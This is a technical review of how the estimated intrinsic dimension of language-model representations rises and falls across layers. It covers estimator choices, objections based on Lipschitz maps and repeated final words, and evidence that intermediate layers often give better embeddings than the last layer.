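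A harder problem is that shuffling both removes linguistic structure and produces text unlike anything in the training data. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak depends on "meaningful linguistic processing", but the low ID on shuffled text could also be a general response to unfamiliar input. Grammatical but meaningless sentences would help separate these explanations, since they keep some of the structure that shuffling destroys.

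The researchers computed profiles from published Pythia checkpoints at several stages of training, up to the final step, 143,000. The ID grew at all layers during training, and the profile, which had no peak in untrained models, became more peaked. At step 512 the researchers used a neighbourhood size of $k = 4$ on two of the corpora, compared with 32 or 64 later. Smaller neighbourhoods tend to give higher estimates, so this difference should have made the growth look smaller than it was.

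**Model size.** The profiles of Pythia 2.8B and 12B, measured only on WikiText, resembled that of Pythia 6.9B. The peak was higher in larger models, but it did not grow in proportion to the number of components in their vectors. It rose much more from 2.8B to 6.9B, where the number of components increases by 60%, than from 6.9B to 12B, where it increases by 25%.

Together these controls make a good case that estimated dimension rises and then falls with depth. The rise and fall exceed the variation between samples, and they depend on training and word order. But the controls cannot distinguish processing phases from gradual refinement. A network that improved its prediction by small steps of one kind could give the same results, because it would have to learn those steps during training and could predict almost nothing in shuffled text.

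### Where the peak begins and ends

Cheng and colleagues mark the end of the peak at the inflection point after the maximum, where the estimated dimension falls most steeply, and the start at the point on the rising side where the dimension has the same value. The layer numbers given for the peak depend on this convention.

A bell curve shows what this rule does. Suppose the ID at layer $\ell$ exceeds its baseline by an amount proportional to

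$$h(\ell) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-13)^2}{2\cdot 7^2}\right)$$

This curve is smooth and has no boundaries. Its inflection points lie 7 layers on either side of the maximum, so the convention gives a "phase" from layer 6 to layer 20, almost exactly the span reported for four of the five models. At both edges the curve is still at $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%, of its maximum height.

The edges of a hump summarize its location and width reasonably well, and they can be used to compare models. They don't show whether the network's processing changes at those layers.

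The rule also uses the height at the end to locate the beginning, so two models with identical rises can receive different onsets if the dimension levels off sooner in one of them. This matters for the paper's claim about onset and model quality.

### The peak and prediction quality

Cheng and colleagues asked whether better language models have higher or earlier peaks. They measured quality by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Lower surprisal means better prediction. They computed rank correlations across 15 points, one for each pair of model and corpus.

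| Property of the peak | Correlation with surprisal | p-value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ID | −0.46 | 0.09 | higher peak, better prediction |
| Layer at which the peak begins | 0.65 | 0.01 | earlier peak, better prediction |

They describe the first result as a marginal tendency and the second as significant. Their explanation is that the high-dimensional layers complete an analysis of the text, so a model that finishes this early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

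The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.01 makes it look. The 15 points come from only five models, and each model's peak begins at nearly the same layer on every corpus, so there are little more than five separate onsets. With five independent points, a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction would arise by chance about 23% of the time. The models also differ in training data and design, either of which could affect both the onset and the surprisal.

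Differences between corpora may also explain some of the correlation with peak height, since Bookcorpus lowered the peak in every model. The choice of $k$ may have contributed too. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest IDs, were measured with $k$ = 16 or 32, while Mistral was measured with 64 or 128. Halving or doubling $k$ made little difference within a model, but $k$ differs by a factor of four between OPT and Mistral on every corpus.

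A stronger test would compare many models that share a design and training data but differ in how well they predict. The Pythia checkpoints partly fit this description, and the peak grows as the model improves. But almost everything else about a network also changes during training, so the checkpoints cannot isolate the role of dimension.

### Later measurements on language models

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, measured six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: the previously measured Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, along with Pythia-12B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B and a newer, larger OLMo. The cloud again consisted of 10,000 last-token representations, but each text was 100 words long and the estimator was TwoNN. Estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and the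 variation between samples was too small to see in the plots.

This replication is useful because TwoNN uses only a point's two nearest neighbours, while the earlier study typically used the 32nd and the 64th. The first peak appears at both scales. The late peak is less stable. Baroni and colleagues report one in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen, but not in Llama or Mistral, where the earlier study had found one on shorter texts. The two papers share authors, so the replication is not fully independent. It also uses a similar rule for the edges of the peak, which Baroni and colleagues call heuristic.

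The same paper shows that the hump depends on the kind of text, even when the text is well formed. On a set of constructed sentences with ambiguous structure, the ID mostly declined with depth. The researchers attribute this to variation in the sentences' final words, which could be nouns, adverbs or adjectives. In another pair of conditions that shared the same vocabulary, sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters" produced a clear peak at the usual layers, while sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" did not. Coherent text is therefore not enough to produce a peak at those layers, and the sample may also need to be varied.

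*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) extended the measurement to smaller models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper calls the profile an "hourglass", but the curve it describes rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls.

| Model | Layers | Vector length | Peak ID, TwoNN | Peak ID, MLE | Final-layer ID, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 12 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
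| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peaks lie at about 40% to 60% of the network's depth, such as layer 20 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 13 of 24 in OPT-1.3B. Mabrok emphasises that the height of the TwoNN peak varies little between models. GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, yet its peak is only 1.0 higher. But in Cheng and colleagues' comparison of Pythia models, the peak grew noticeably with model size.

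The method may account for much of this disagreement. Mabrok pooled the vectors from every token position, so each cloud mixes tokens that have almost no context with tokens that have a lot. Each cloud also had only about 1,800 points. Nearest-neighbour estimators tend to underestimate dimension more when the true dimension is higher, and with so few points this would push the peaks of different models closer together.

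The widest survey, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), covers 28 models and estimates dimension with MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE. Its inputs are multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, sentiment and causal reasoning. Most estimates fell between 5 and 37. Larger models tended to reach their peak estimated dimension earlier in the network.

Joshi and colleagues measured the last token at two places in each layer: the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after that output is added. They found the hump in the MLP outputs, whereas the studies above measured the residual stream, though these findings are often grouped together. In Joshi and colleagues' measurements, the estimated dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly and more nearly in one direction. The two results are compatible because an MLP output is only the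 latest term in a running sum, so the updates can vary in many directions at mid-depth without causing a matching peak in the sum.

Even in the MLP outputs, the hump appeared only where the model answered clearly better than the baseline. It was sharp on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and flatter on science questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On arithmetic problems, the residual stream of some larger Pythia models had a trough where the other studies report a peak. Those prompts all ended in the same token and differed only in two small numbers and the operation. They may have been too similar for the dimension to expand as it does on ordinary text.

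Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the ID of the final layer was related to performance. Within the LLaMA family, lower final-layer ID was associated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the relation varied greatly between datasets. Across all the models that beat the baseline, the relation disappeared. This shows that relations between dimension and quality found in a few similar models may not hold more widely, though it does not directly test the earlier claims about the height and onset of the peak.

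### Agreement across studies

On varied, ordinary text, a hump in the first two-thirds or so of the network is a robust finding. It appears with all three estimators, in last-token and pooled clouds, and in eight families of language models. Beyond that, the profiles differ in several respects:

- **Position.** OPT peaks late in both studies that include it: at layers 17 to 23 of 32 in the large version, and at layer 13 of 24 in a smaller one. The peak of GPT-2 XL lies at about 42% of its depth. The differences between models may therefore belong to particular families, although two OPT models are not enough to establish this.
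- **Later layers.** The dimension can settle on a plateau, rise to a second peak or simply fall. In a preliminary analysis of film-review sentences, Valeriani and colleagues found no second peak in GPT-2 XL but three peaks in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.
- **Height.** The peak grows with size in ESM-2, image GPT and the larger Pythia models, but hardly at all in the small models that Mabrok measured.

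The studies also differ on which part of the profile they associate with meaning. Valeriani and colleagues found the most information about protein ancestry and image class in the low-dimensional layers after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues place the first full linguistic analysis of the input in the layers around the peak.

### Whether the edges are sharp

None of the language studies reports how much of the change in dimension occurs within a few layers, so their figures allow only a rough estimate. In the bell curve that spans layers 6 to 20, the steepest three layers account for about 26% of the rise from the baseline to the maximum. If the rise were even across the 13 layers before the maximum, any three would account for 23%. A hump as broad as the one in Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral is therefore compatible with an almost uniform rise.

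OPT is a better candidate for a sharp boundary. A bell curve with edges at layers 17 and 23 completes about 56% of its rise in three layers, which would nearly meet the earlier standard that a handful of layers account for most of the change. However, OPT is only one of five models, and its real profile may not be a bell curve.

These profiles also cannot show whether individual texts change abruptly at different layers, because intrinsic dimension is a property of the whole cloud of last-token representations, not of any single one.

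The clearest reported break is in the protein models, at the end of the peak. Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of each point's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next. This share was about 0.5 over the first 40% of the network, and on the plateau it was above 0.9 in the two larger models. So the dimension and the rate of rearrangement drop at about the same depth. In image GPT, the change was smaller and more gradual, from about 0.7 to 0.9.

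Even the protein result is weaker evidence than two independent measures changing abruptly together would be, because both quantities are calculated from nearest-neighbour distances among the same points. Smaller updates relative to the residual stream would also be enough to increase the overlap between neighbouring layers.

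## Objections to reading the estimates as dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) accept that ID estimates rise and fall with depth, but argue mathematically that the dimension itself cannot rise, so the estimates must be tracking something else. Osman and colleagues (2026) show experimentally that an estimate can depend heavily on how often the same final word recurs in the sample. Neither group disputes that the ID profile has a hump, but their objections matter because researchers often interpret the hump as evidence that middle layers represent more independent features of the text.

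### Why a Lipschitz map cannot raise dimension

A function $f$ is *Lipschitz* if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of points. It can stretch the distance between two points, but never by more than a factor of $L$.

Schulte and Rügamer work mainly with the *pointwise dimension*, defined at a point $x$ as

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

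Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a random point falls in it. If the points evenly fill a $d$-dimensional region, this probability is proportional to $r^d$, and the quotient tends to $d$. The definition applies the estimators' counting rule in the limit of infinitely small balls. The maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE are all meant to estimate this limit.

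To prove this, suppose $f$ sends $x$ to $y$. Every point within $r/L$ of $x$ lands within $r$ of $y$, so the ball of radius $r$ around $y$ holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r/L$ around $x$. The higher the dimension, the faster the probability in a ball vanishes as the ball shrinks. The probability around $y$ cannot vanish faster than the probability around $x$, so the dimension at $y$ cannot be higher. The constant $L$ does not affect the dimension because $\log(r/L)$ and $\log r$ differ by a fixed amount while both go to minus infinity. A similar argument applies to the *Hausdorff dimension*, which mathematicians define by covering a set with ever smaller pieces.

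Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear layers, common activation functions, normalisation and residual additions. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, so the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The estimates nevertheless rise in the early layers of language models and image classifiers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension, even for comparing layers. They also consider whether the data might lie on several separate surfaces instead of one. The dimension still cannot rise in that case, and the estimates rose even within single classes of images in ResNet-34, an image classifier.

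Standard dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz on its whole input space, but it is Lipschitz on any bounded subset. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its representations all lie in a bounded region. The exception for self-attention therefore does little to answer the objection to the ID profiles.

A more serious exception is routing that sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, because a tiny change in the input can change which blocks process the token. The five language models Cheng and colleagues measured do not use such routing.

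### The last token is only part of the state

The theorem concerns a map from one layer's complete output to the next layer's, and in a transformer the complete output consists of the vectors of all the tokens. Most studies of language models measure only the last token's vector, which each layer computes from the previous layer's vectors for all the tokens. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence but still treat the rise in their last-token estimates as a violation of the theorem.

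This argument is an original analysis, not a published reply. It uses texts of two tokens, each with a vector of two entries. The first token's vector holds a number $x_1$ and the last token's holds a number $x_2$, which vary independently and continuously from text to text. An attention block then copies $x_1$ into the empty entry of the last token's vector.

| | First token | Last token | Dimension of last token's vector | Dimension of both vectors together |
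|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | $(x_1, 0)$ | $(x_2, 0)$ | 1 | 2 |
| After attention | $(x_1, 0)$ | $(x_2, x_1)$ | 2 | 2 |

This map is linear and therefore Lipschitz. The dimension of the joint state stays at 2, but the dimension of the last token's vector rises from 1 to 2. If a later block removed $x_2$, that dimension would fall back to 1. The true dimension of a network's last-token representations can therefore rise and then fall without violating the theorem at any step.

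Trained models also move information between tokens in this way. Before the first layer, the last token's vector depends only on the token's identity and, in some models, its position. All 20-token texts that end in "the" therefore start with the same last-token vector, and attention then separates them according to the earlier tokens. No function of that vector alone could separate them, because a function gives identical outputs for identical inputs. So the theorem's premise fails for this vector at the first layer.

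Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts lead to different last-token representations, except at parameter settings that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of reaching. One step of the proof uses the mechanism from the example above, in which the last position attends almost entirely to an earlier token and encodes it. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same representation.

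The theorem does bound the dimension of the last token's vector. Selecting one vector from the joint state is also a Lipschitz map, so the dimension of that vector cannot exceed the joint dimension of all the input vectors. For a text of 20 tokens, this bound may be far above the reported estimates.

Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens for proteins and images, which leaves the same gap, because the average at one layer does not determine the average at the next. The gap is clearest in the vision transformers that Schulte and Rügamer tested, where they followed the classification token. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so its dimension is zero at the input, and it must begin to vary for the model to tell images apart.

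With convolutional networks, by contrast, researchers usually measure a layer's whole output. The theorem then applies directly, so a rise in the estimates cannot be a rise in pointwise dimension.

The dimension of last-token representations can rise because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so a rise does not require a distinct processing phase. For example, a network that added information from one more token at each layer would raise the dimension in equal steps.

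### Dimension zero and the question of scale

Schulte and Rügamer's second argument applies only to models that read tokens. A vocabulary is finite, so all texts of finite length can be put in a numbered list. The representations that a model can produce at a given layer therefore form a countable set, and every countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero.

The pointwise dimension is also zero. Each text that can occur has some probability $c$ above zero, so a ball of any radius $r$ around its representation has probability at least $c$. The logarithm of this probability stays bounded while $\log r$ goes to minus infinity, so their quotient tends to zero. Under these definitions, every layer of every language model has dimension zero, and the profile across layers is flat. The two-token example is not a counterexample, because it assumed numbers that vary continuously.

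The paper does not extend the argument to images, because one picture can change smoothly into another, while there is no gradual change from one token to another. It treats the finite number of pixel values as a side effect of digital storage.

The mathematics is correct, but it concerns distances far smaller than those the estimators use. For example, a square grid of a million points, with sides of length 1 and neighbours 0.001 apart, strictly has dimension zero. But if a circle's radius is well above 0.001 and well below 1, doubling it multiplies the number of points inside by about four, so the grid behaves like a surface at those distances. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. A sample of 10,000 texts is much too sparse to show that these strings are isolated points, except at the input, where texts with the same last token coincide.

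The strength of the argument depends on the definition of intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues treat two definitions as equivalent: the number of independent features needed to describe the data locally, and the dimension of the region from which the data come. Under the second definition, the dimension is zero for token strings, but the first can still make sense if "locally" refers to neighbourhoods of a stated size. Their search for a plateau across scales fits this reading.

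A dimension measured at a finite scale can rise under a Lipschitz map, even in a convolutional network. For example, a cloud of points might have a width of 1 in two directions and only 0.0001 in 20 others. In a sample of 10,000 points, neighbours lie much farther apart than 0.0001, so the estimate is about 2. If a layer stretches the 20 thin directions by a factor of 10,000, the cloud fills a 22-dimensional cube and the estimate rises to well over 10, although the pointwise dimension is 22 both before and after.

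In the proof, $L$ drops out only in the limit as $r$ goes to 0. With $L = 10{,}000$, the logarithms of $r$ and $r/L$ still differ by 10% when $r$ is $10^{-40}$, which is far smaller than the distance between neighbours in any real sample. The theorem therefore barely restricts estimates at the scales researchers use.

An estimate made at a finite scale, however, depends on the sample size and on how strongly the network amplifies each direction, so a layer has no single true value. A higher estimate also doesn't prove that a layer holds more information, because the layer may have enlarged differences that were already present but too small to affect the distances between neighbours.

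Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, take a similar position. They accept the theorem and use layer profiles to study the geometry of representations, without claiming that the profiles give true dimensions. In four convolutional networks, similar rises and falls appeared with three estimators: TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator, and a method that compares distances and angles with those in simulated clouds of known dimension.

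The height of the peak was much less certain. Changing how the third method matched the angles altered its estimates at the peak by 100 to 214 dimensions. One source of error was variation in the vectors' distance from the centre of the cloud. On artificial data with 70 dimensions, this variation lowered one version's estimate to 22.8, and removing it raised the estimate to 71.9. The shape of a profile may therefore be more reliable than its height.

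### Irregularities among token embeddings

The estimators also assume that the points lie near a *manifold*, a surface that looks flat at close range and has the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025, *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*) tested this on the vectors four models assign to the tokens in their vocabularies. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a growing radius and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. Near a point on a gently curved manifold, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension. They rejected the assumption at a token if the slope changed by more than chance could explain.

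| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens where the test rejects a manifold | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected a manifold at only about 0.1% of the tokens in each model, too few on their own to much affect an average over the cloud. The variation in local dimension is a bigger problem. At small radii, the middle half of Mistral's tokens had estimates between 9 and 220, so a single number for the cloud combines neighbourhoods with very different geometry.

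The test depends on the largest radius at which a manifold should still look flat, which the researchers chose by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If that radius was too large, a rejection could result from strong curvature rather than a break in the surface. A failure to reject also does not show that the neighbourhood is regular.

Robinson and colleagues also prove that irregularities in the vocabulary can persist into a model's output under certain conditions. However, they measured only the fixed vectors at the input. Their results show that the usual assumption can fail for those vectors, but not how badly it fails for the last-token representations of different texts.

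### What changes when the estimate rises

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for what drives the estimates in practice. They took last-token representations of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and measured the distance from each point to its neighbours. These distances grew with depth. They set aside the final layer, where an extra normalisation step changes the vectors abruptly. In the early layers, distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. In later layers, distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster.

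When the distances from a point to its neighbours grow by similar amounts, their ratios move closer to 1 and the estimated dimension rises. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours lie at distances of 10 and 11. The estimate from this one point is 1/ln(11/10), or about 10.5. Adding 20 to both distances gives 30 and 31, which raises the estimate to about 30.5. Multiplying both by three instead would leave the estimate at 10.5, because their ratio wouldn't change.

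Schulte and Rügamer rule out vector length and cosine similarity as proposed causes. Vector length is the same at every layer, and the average cosine similarity between texts varied little across layers, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia.

The remaining candidate is the *norm*, a vector's distance from the origin. Norms grew with depth much as the neighbour distances did, and the authors think this growth likely caused the larger distances. They suggest that the model moves the last-token representations into different regions of the space as it adds each text's context.

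Growing norms can explain why the distances increase, but not why their ratios shrink, because uniform expansion of the cloud would leave the ratios, and so every estimate, unchanged. The norms also keep growing in the later layers, where the estimates fall. In the convolutional networks, the norms tended to shrink with depth, yet the estimates still rose and fell. The estimates must therefore also reflect a change in the cloud's shape.

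The layers may add differences between texts in many new directions. If these differences are independent of the existing ones, they add a similar amount to the squared distance between almost any two texts, which brings the ratios closer to 1. The measured distances are therefore what one would expect from a real increase in the number of directions at that scale, and do not show that the estimated increase is spurious.

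The entropy measurements support this interpretation. Schulte and Rügamer computed matrix-based entropy over a cloud with one vector per text, after subtracting the mean vector. This entropy measures spread across directions and does not change when the cloud expands uniformly. In all three language models, it rose strongly in early layers and fell in later ones, much as the estimated ID did. The two curves were also similar in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer propose that ID profiles mainly reflect how variation is distributed over straight directions in the space.

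This result strengthens the evidence for the hump but weakens the case for calling it a rise in dimension. Entropy does not depend on the ratios of neighbour distances, and the theorem does not rule out a rise in entropy, so the hump is unlikely to be a quirk of nearest-neighbour estimators.

However, the match does not show that the two measures are interchangeable, because curves that rise and fall at similar depths can have different causes. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) examines how the geometry of representations depends on the way a dataset combines words into sentences. It reports a "striking contrast" between intrinsic dimension, which reflected the meaning of the combinations, and linear dimensionality, which reflected their surface form. The two measures can evidently respond differently to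 a change in the text, even if they follow similar curves across layers.

### How repeated final words change the estimate

Osman and colleagues took an empirical approach and varied the sample. They took passages from Wikipedia, each with three full sentences and part of a fourth, cut off at a chosen noun. From these they built eleven conditions of 10,000 passages each, ranging from a single noun ending every passage to a different noun ending each one. The preceding text always varied, so the conditions differed only in how often the final nouns recurred. They used Qwen3-8B as their main model and repeated the test on seven others, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

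Their explanation begins with the observation that representations of the same word in different contexts usually lie closer together than representations of different words. If a sample of $N$ texts contains $n$ nouns, each noun has $m = N/n$ texts, which form a cluster. The estimate depends on whether a point's $k/2$-th and $k$-th neighbours, the two that GRIDE compares, belong to the point's own cluster:

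- When $k$ is smaller than $m$, both neighbours can end in the same noun as the point itself. The estimate then describes how the context changes the representation of one word, which the researchers call the *local regime*.
- When $k/2$ is at least $m$, both neighbours must end in other nouns. The estimate then describes how different nouns are arranged, which they call the *global regime*.
- Between these two cases, the nearer neighbour can come from inside the cluster while the farther one must come from outside, and the estimate mixes the two.

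The switch therefore begins at $k = m$, which corresponds to

$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

For 10,000 texts, the formula, which has no adjustable parameters, gives 625 nouns at $k = 16$ and about 20 at $k = 512$. When the researchers plotted the estimates for all six scales against $k/m$, the curves nearly coincided, and each switched at the predicted point. The switch appeared at the same place in all eight models. It also appeared with the maximum-likelihood estimator and with a sample that mixed several parts of speech.

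They checked the clustering assumption directly by measuring the share of each point's $m-1$ nearest neighbours that ended in the same noun as the point itself. In early and middle layers, nearly all of them did. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the conditions with the most nouns, which is still far above chance.

**The effect of diversity reverses at the switch.** In the local regime, samples with fewer nouns gave higher estimates. Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger cluster shows more of the ways context can change a word. The clusters' finite size may also contribute, since a neighbourhood that covers most of a small cluster gives a low estimate, just as one that covers most of a sample does. In the global regime, samples with more nouns gave higher estimates, up to a point. At $k = 512$, the results for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost the same.

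**A comparison of word classes can reverse too.** In an ordinary sample, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. This need not mean that nouns have richer meanings, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. At the scale used, $k = 128$, the switch between the local and global regimes occurs at about 78 words, which suggests that the nouns were mostly in the global regime and the prepositions mostly in the local one. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 texts per word, the prepositions had the higher estimates.

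**Late peaks may be artefacts.** In the conditions at the switch, the profile had a second, sharper peak in the late layers. The researchers attribute this peak to the word clusters loosening, which moves neighbourhoods from the local regime toward the global one as depth increases.

This could affect earlier studies that used ordinary text, where some final words are very common and others occur once. If 5% of a 10,000-text sample ends in "the", each of those 500 texts can have $k = 64$ neighbours that all end in "the", while a text that ends in a rare name cannot have 64 neighbours that share its final word. Such a sample contains both regimes and words near the switch. The second peak that Cheng and colleagues found near the output may partly come from this mixture, although no one has tested that on their data.

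Osman and colleagues found the mid-layer peak in both regimes and describe it as relatively stable across scales and conditions. Their two extreme conditions, in which the texts all end in the same noun or all end in different nouns, provide the best control. Neighbours share the final noun at every layer in the first condition and at none in the second, so the estimator cannot move between regimes in either, and such a move cannot produce the peak. This makes lexical diversity an unlikely cause of the peak itself, though the evidence covers only English Wikipedia text and models of up to 12 billion parameters.

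In the single-noun condition, the 10,000 last-token vectors are identical before the first layer, because every input ends in the same noun and Qwen3-8B does not add position information to its token embeddings. Any variation that the estimator later finds among them must come from the preceding text through attention. The peak in this condition therefore reflects differences between the contexts of one word, not variety among the final words.

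## Which layers give the best general-purpose embeddings

The second finding used to argue for phases is that, on many benchmarks, a layer before the last one gives the best embeddings. How much earlier it is depends on the model, the task and how researchers combine the token vectors into one.

### How researchers score a layer

Researchers run the benchmark's texts through the model without changing its weights. They then pool the token vectors at a chosen layer into one vector per text, usually by averaging them (mean pooling) or keeping only the last one (last-token pooling). Encoders such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, also have a special CLS token whose vector can represent the whole text.

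Each type of task scores embeddings differently. For classification, researchers train a probe on the pooled vectors of some labelled texts and measure its accuracy on others. For clustering, they group the vectors with a standard algorithm and compare the groups with known topics. For semantic textual similarity (STS), they take pairs of sentences that people have rated for closeness in meaning, rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and check how well this ranking matches the ranking by human ratings. For reranking, they use the vectors to order several candidate texts and check whether the most relevant come first.

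Repeating the test at every layer gives a curve of scores $M(\ell)$. Papers usually summarise it by the lead of the best layer over the last layer, $L$:

$$G = \max_{\ell} M(\ell) - M(L)$$

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) calls the gain from using the best layer an oracle gain, because finding that layer requires the test scores.

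### Results on text

The best-known evidence comes from *Layer by Layer*, which Oscar Skean and colleagues presented at ICML 2025. They tested several kinds of model:

- Pythia and Llama 3, which are causal transformers
- BERT, an encoder
- LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 that allows attention in both directions and has had further training to produce embeddings
- Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention

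The 32 tasks came from MTEB. Ten were classification tasks, nine STS, six clustering, four reranking and three pair classification, such as deciding whether two questions are duplicates. The average gain across these tasks was 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The researchers describe the advantage as consistent across architectures.

An earlier workshop paper, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), *Does Representation Matter?*, gives figures for three individual models:

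| Model | Average score, last layer | Average score, best layer | Gain in points | Tasks on which an earlier layer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 | 100% |

These gains are all near the bottom of the 2% to 16% range, so 16% is not typical. The three models also differ in design and training, so the table cannot show how the gain depends on model size. *Layer by Layer* compares Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters on measures such as entropy and curvature, but not on task scores.

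*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal et al., 2026) tested 25 smaller models on 13 datasets. Across 383 comparisons on encoders, the best layer beat the last by 3.00 points on average. The position of the best layer varied with the task and the pooling method. In classification, 42.2% of runs peaked in the first third of the network, while STS and pair classification more often peaked in the middle or late layers. Runs peaked early 61.1% of the time with mean pooling and late 66.8% of the time with the CLS vector.

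Two other studies place the best layers of language models later than mid-depth. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) builds its embeddings from attention values, the vectors that attention blocks pass between tokens, instead of hidden states. It compared ranges of layers in Llama 2 on 14 MTEB tasks:

| Layers used, by depth | Average over 14 tasks | Emotion classification | SciFact retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
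| 0–20% | 42.40 | 36.66 | 31.50 |
| 20–50% | 42.13 | 40.78 | 28.89 |
| 50–85% | 51.81 | 40.73 | 54.29 |
| 50–100% | 50.94 | 39.54 | 52.41 |

Leaving out the last 15% of the layers improved the average by less than a point, and the layers just before mid-depth did no better than the earliest ones. The gap between layer ranges also varied greatly by task. The 20–50% and 50–85% ranges were equally good for recognising emotions, but the later range scored nearly twice as high for finding scientific abstracts relevant to a claim.

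*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a curve with a different shape. On classification, pair classification, retrieval and STS, scores rose from the early to the middle layers, then fell before recovering near the output. They usually peaked within the last few layers, though not always at the final one. There is therefore much better evidence that the last layer is often not the best than that the best layer is near the middle.

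### Images, DNA and other modalities

Researchers knew about the advantage of intermediate layers in image models before they studied it in large language models. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) name Image GPT (the pixel-predicting transformer whose ID profile appears earlier), AIM (which predicts successive patches of an image) and Toto (a video model) as autoregressive models whose intermediate layers excel at other tasks. From their own experiments in several modalities, they conclude that useful information does not increase steadily with depth, and that combining several layers works better than relying on the last one.

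*Layer by Layer* tested image models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy peaked at intermediate layers in AIM but rose all the way to the last layer in ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. Of these models, only AIM is trained autoregressively, learning to predict each image patch from the ones before it. The researchers concluded that autoregressive training is the main reason performance peaks at intermediate layers.

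A larger study makes this division look less clean. Odonnat and colleagues probed 15 image models on 18 datasets, at eight points inside each layer. For the 307-million-parameter version of each family, the best combination of layer and point beat the output of the last layer by these average margins:

| Model | Training | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | image labels | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised, not autoregressive | 2.4 |
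| AIMv2 | autoregressive | 1.8 |
| DINOv3 | self-supervised, not autoregressive | 1.7 |

AIMv2 does not stand out, though it should if autoregressive training were the main cause. Part of each gain comes from choosing a better point within a layer, so the comparison does not test depth alone. Across all 15 models, choosing the best layer without changing the point recovered only 31.9% of the full gain.

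The choice of dataset may explain part of the disagreement. Odonnat and colleagues found larger gains on datasets that were harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.87. When they trained a probe on clean photographs and tested it on corrupted ones, the best layer was earlier when the corruption was more severe. A test on ImageNet alone could therefore miss an advantage that appears on less familiar images.

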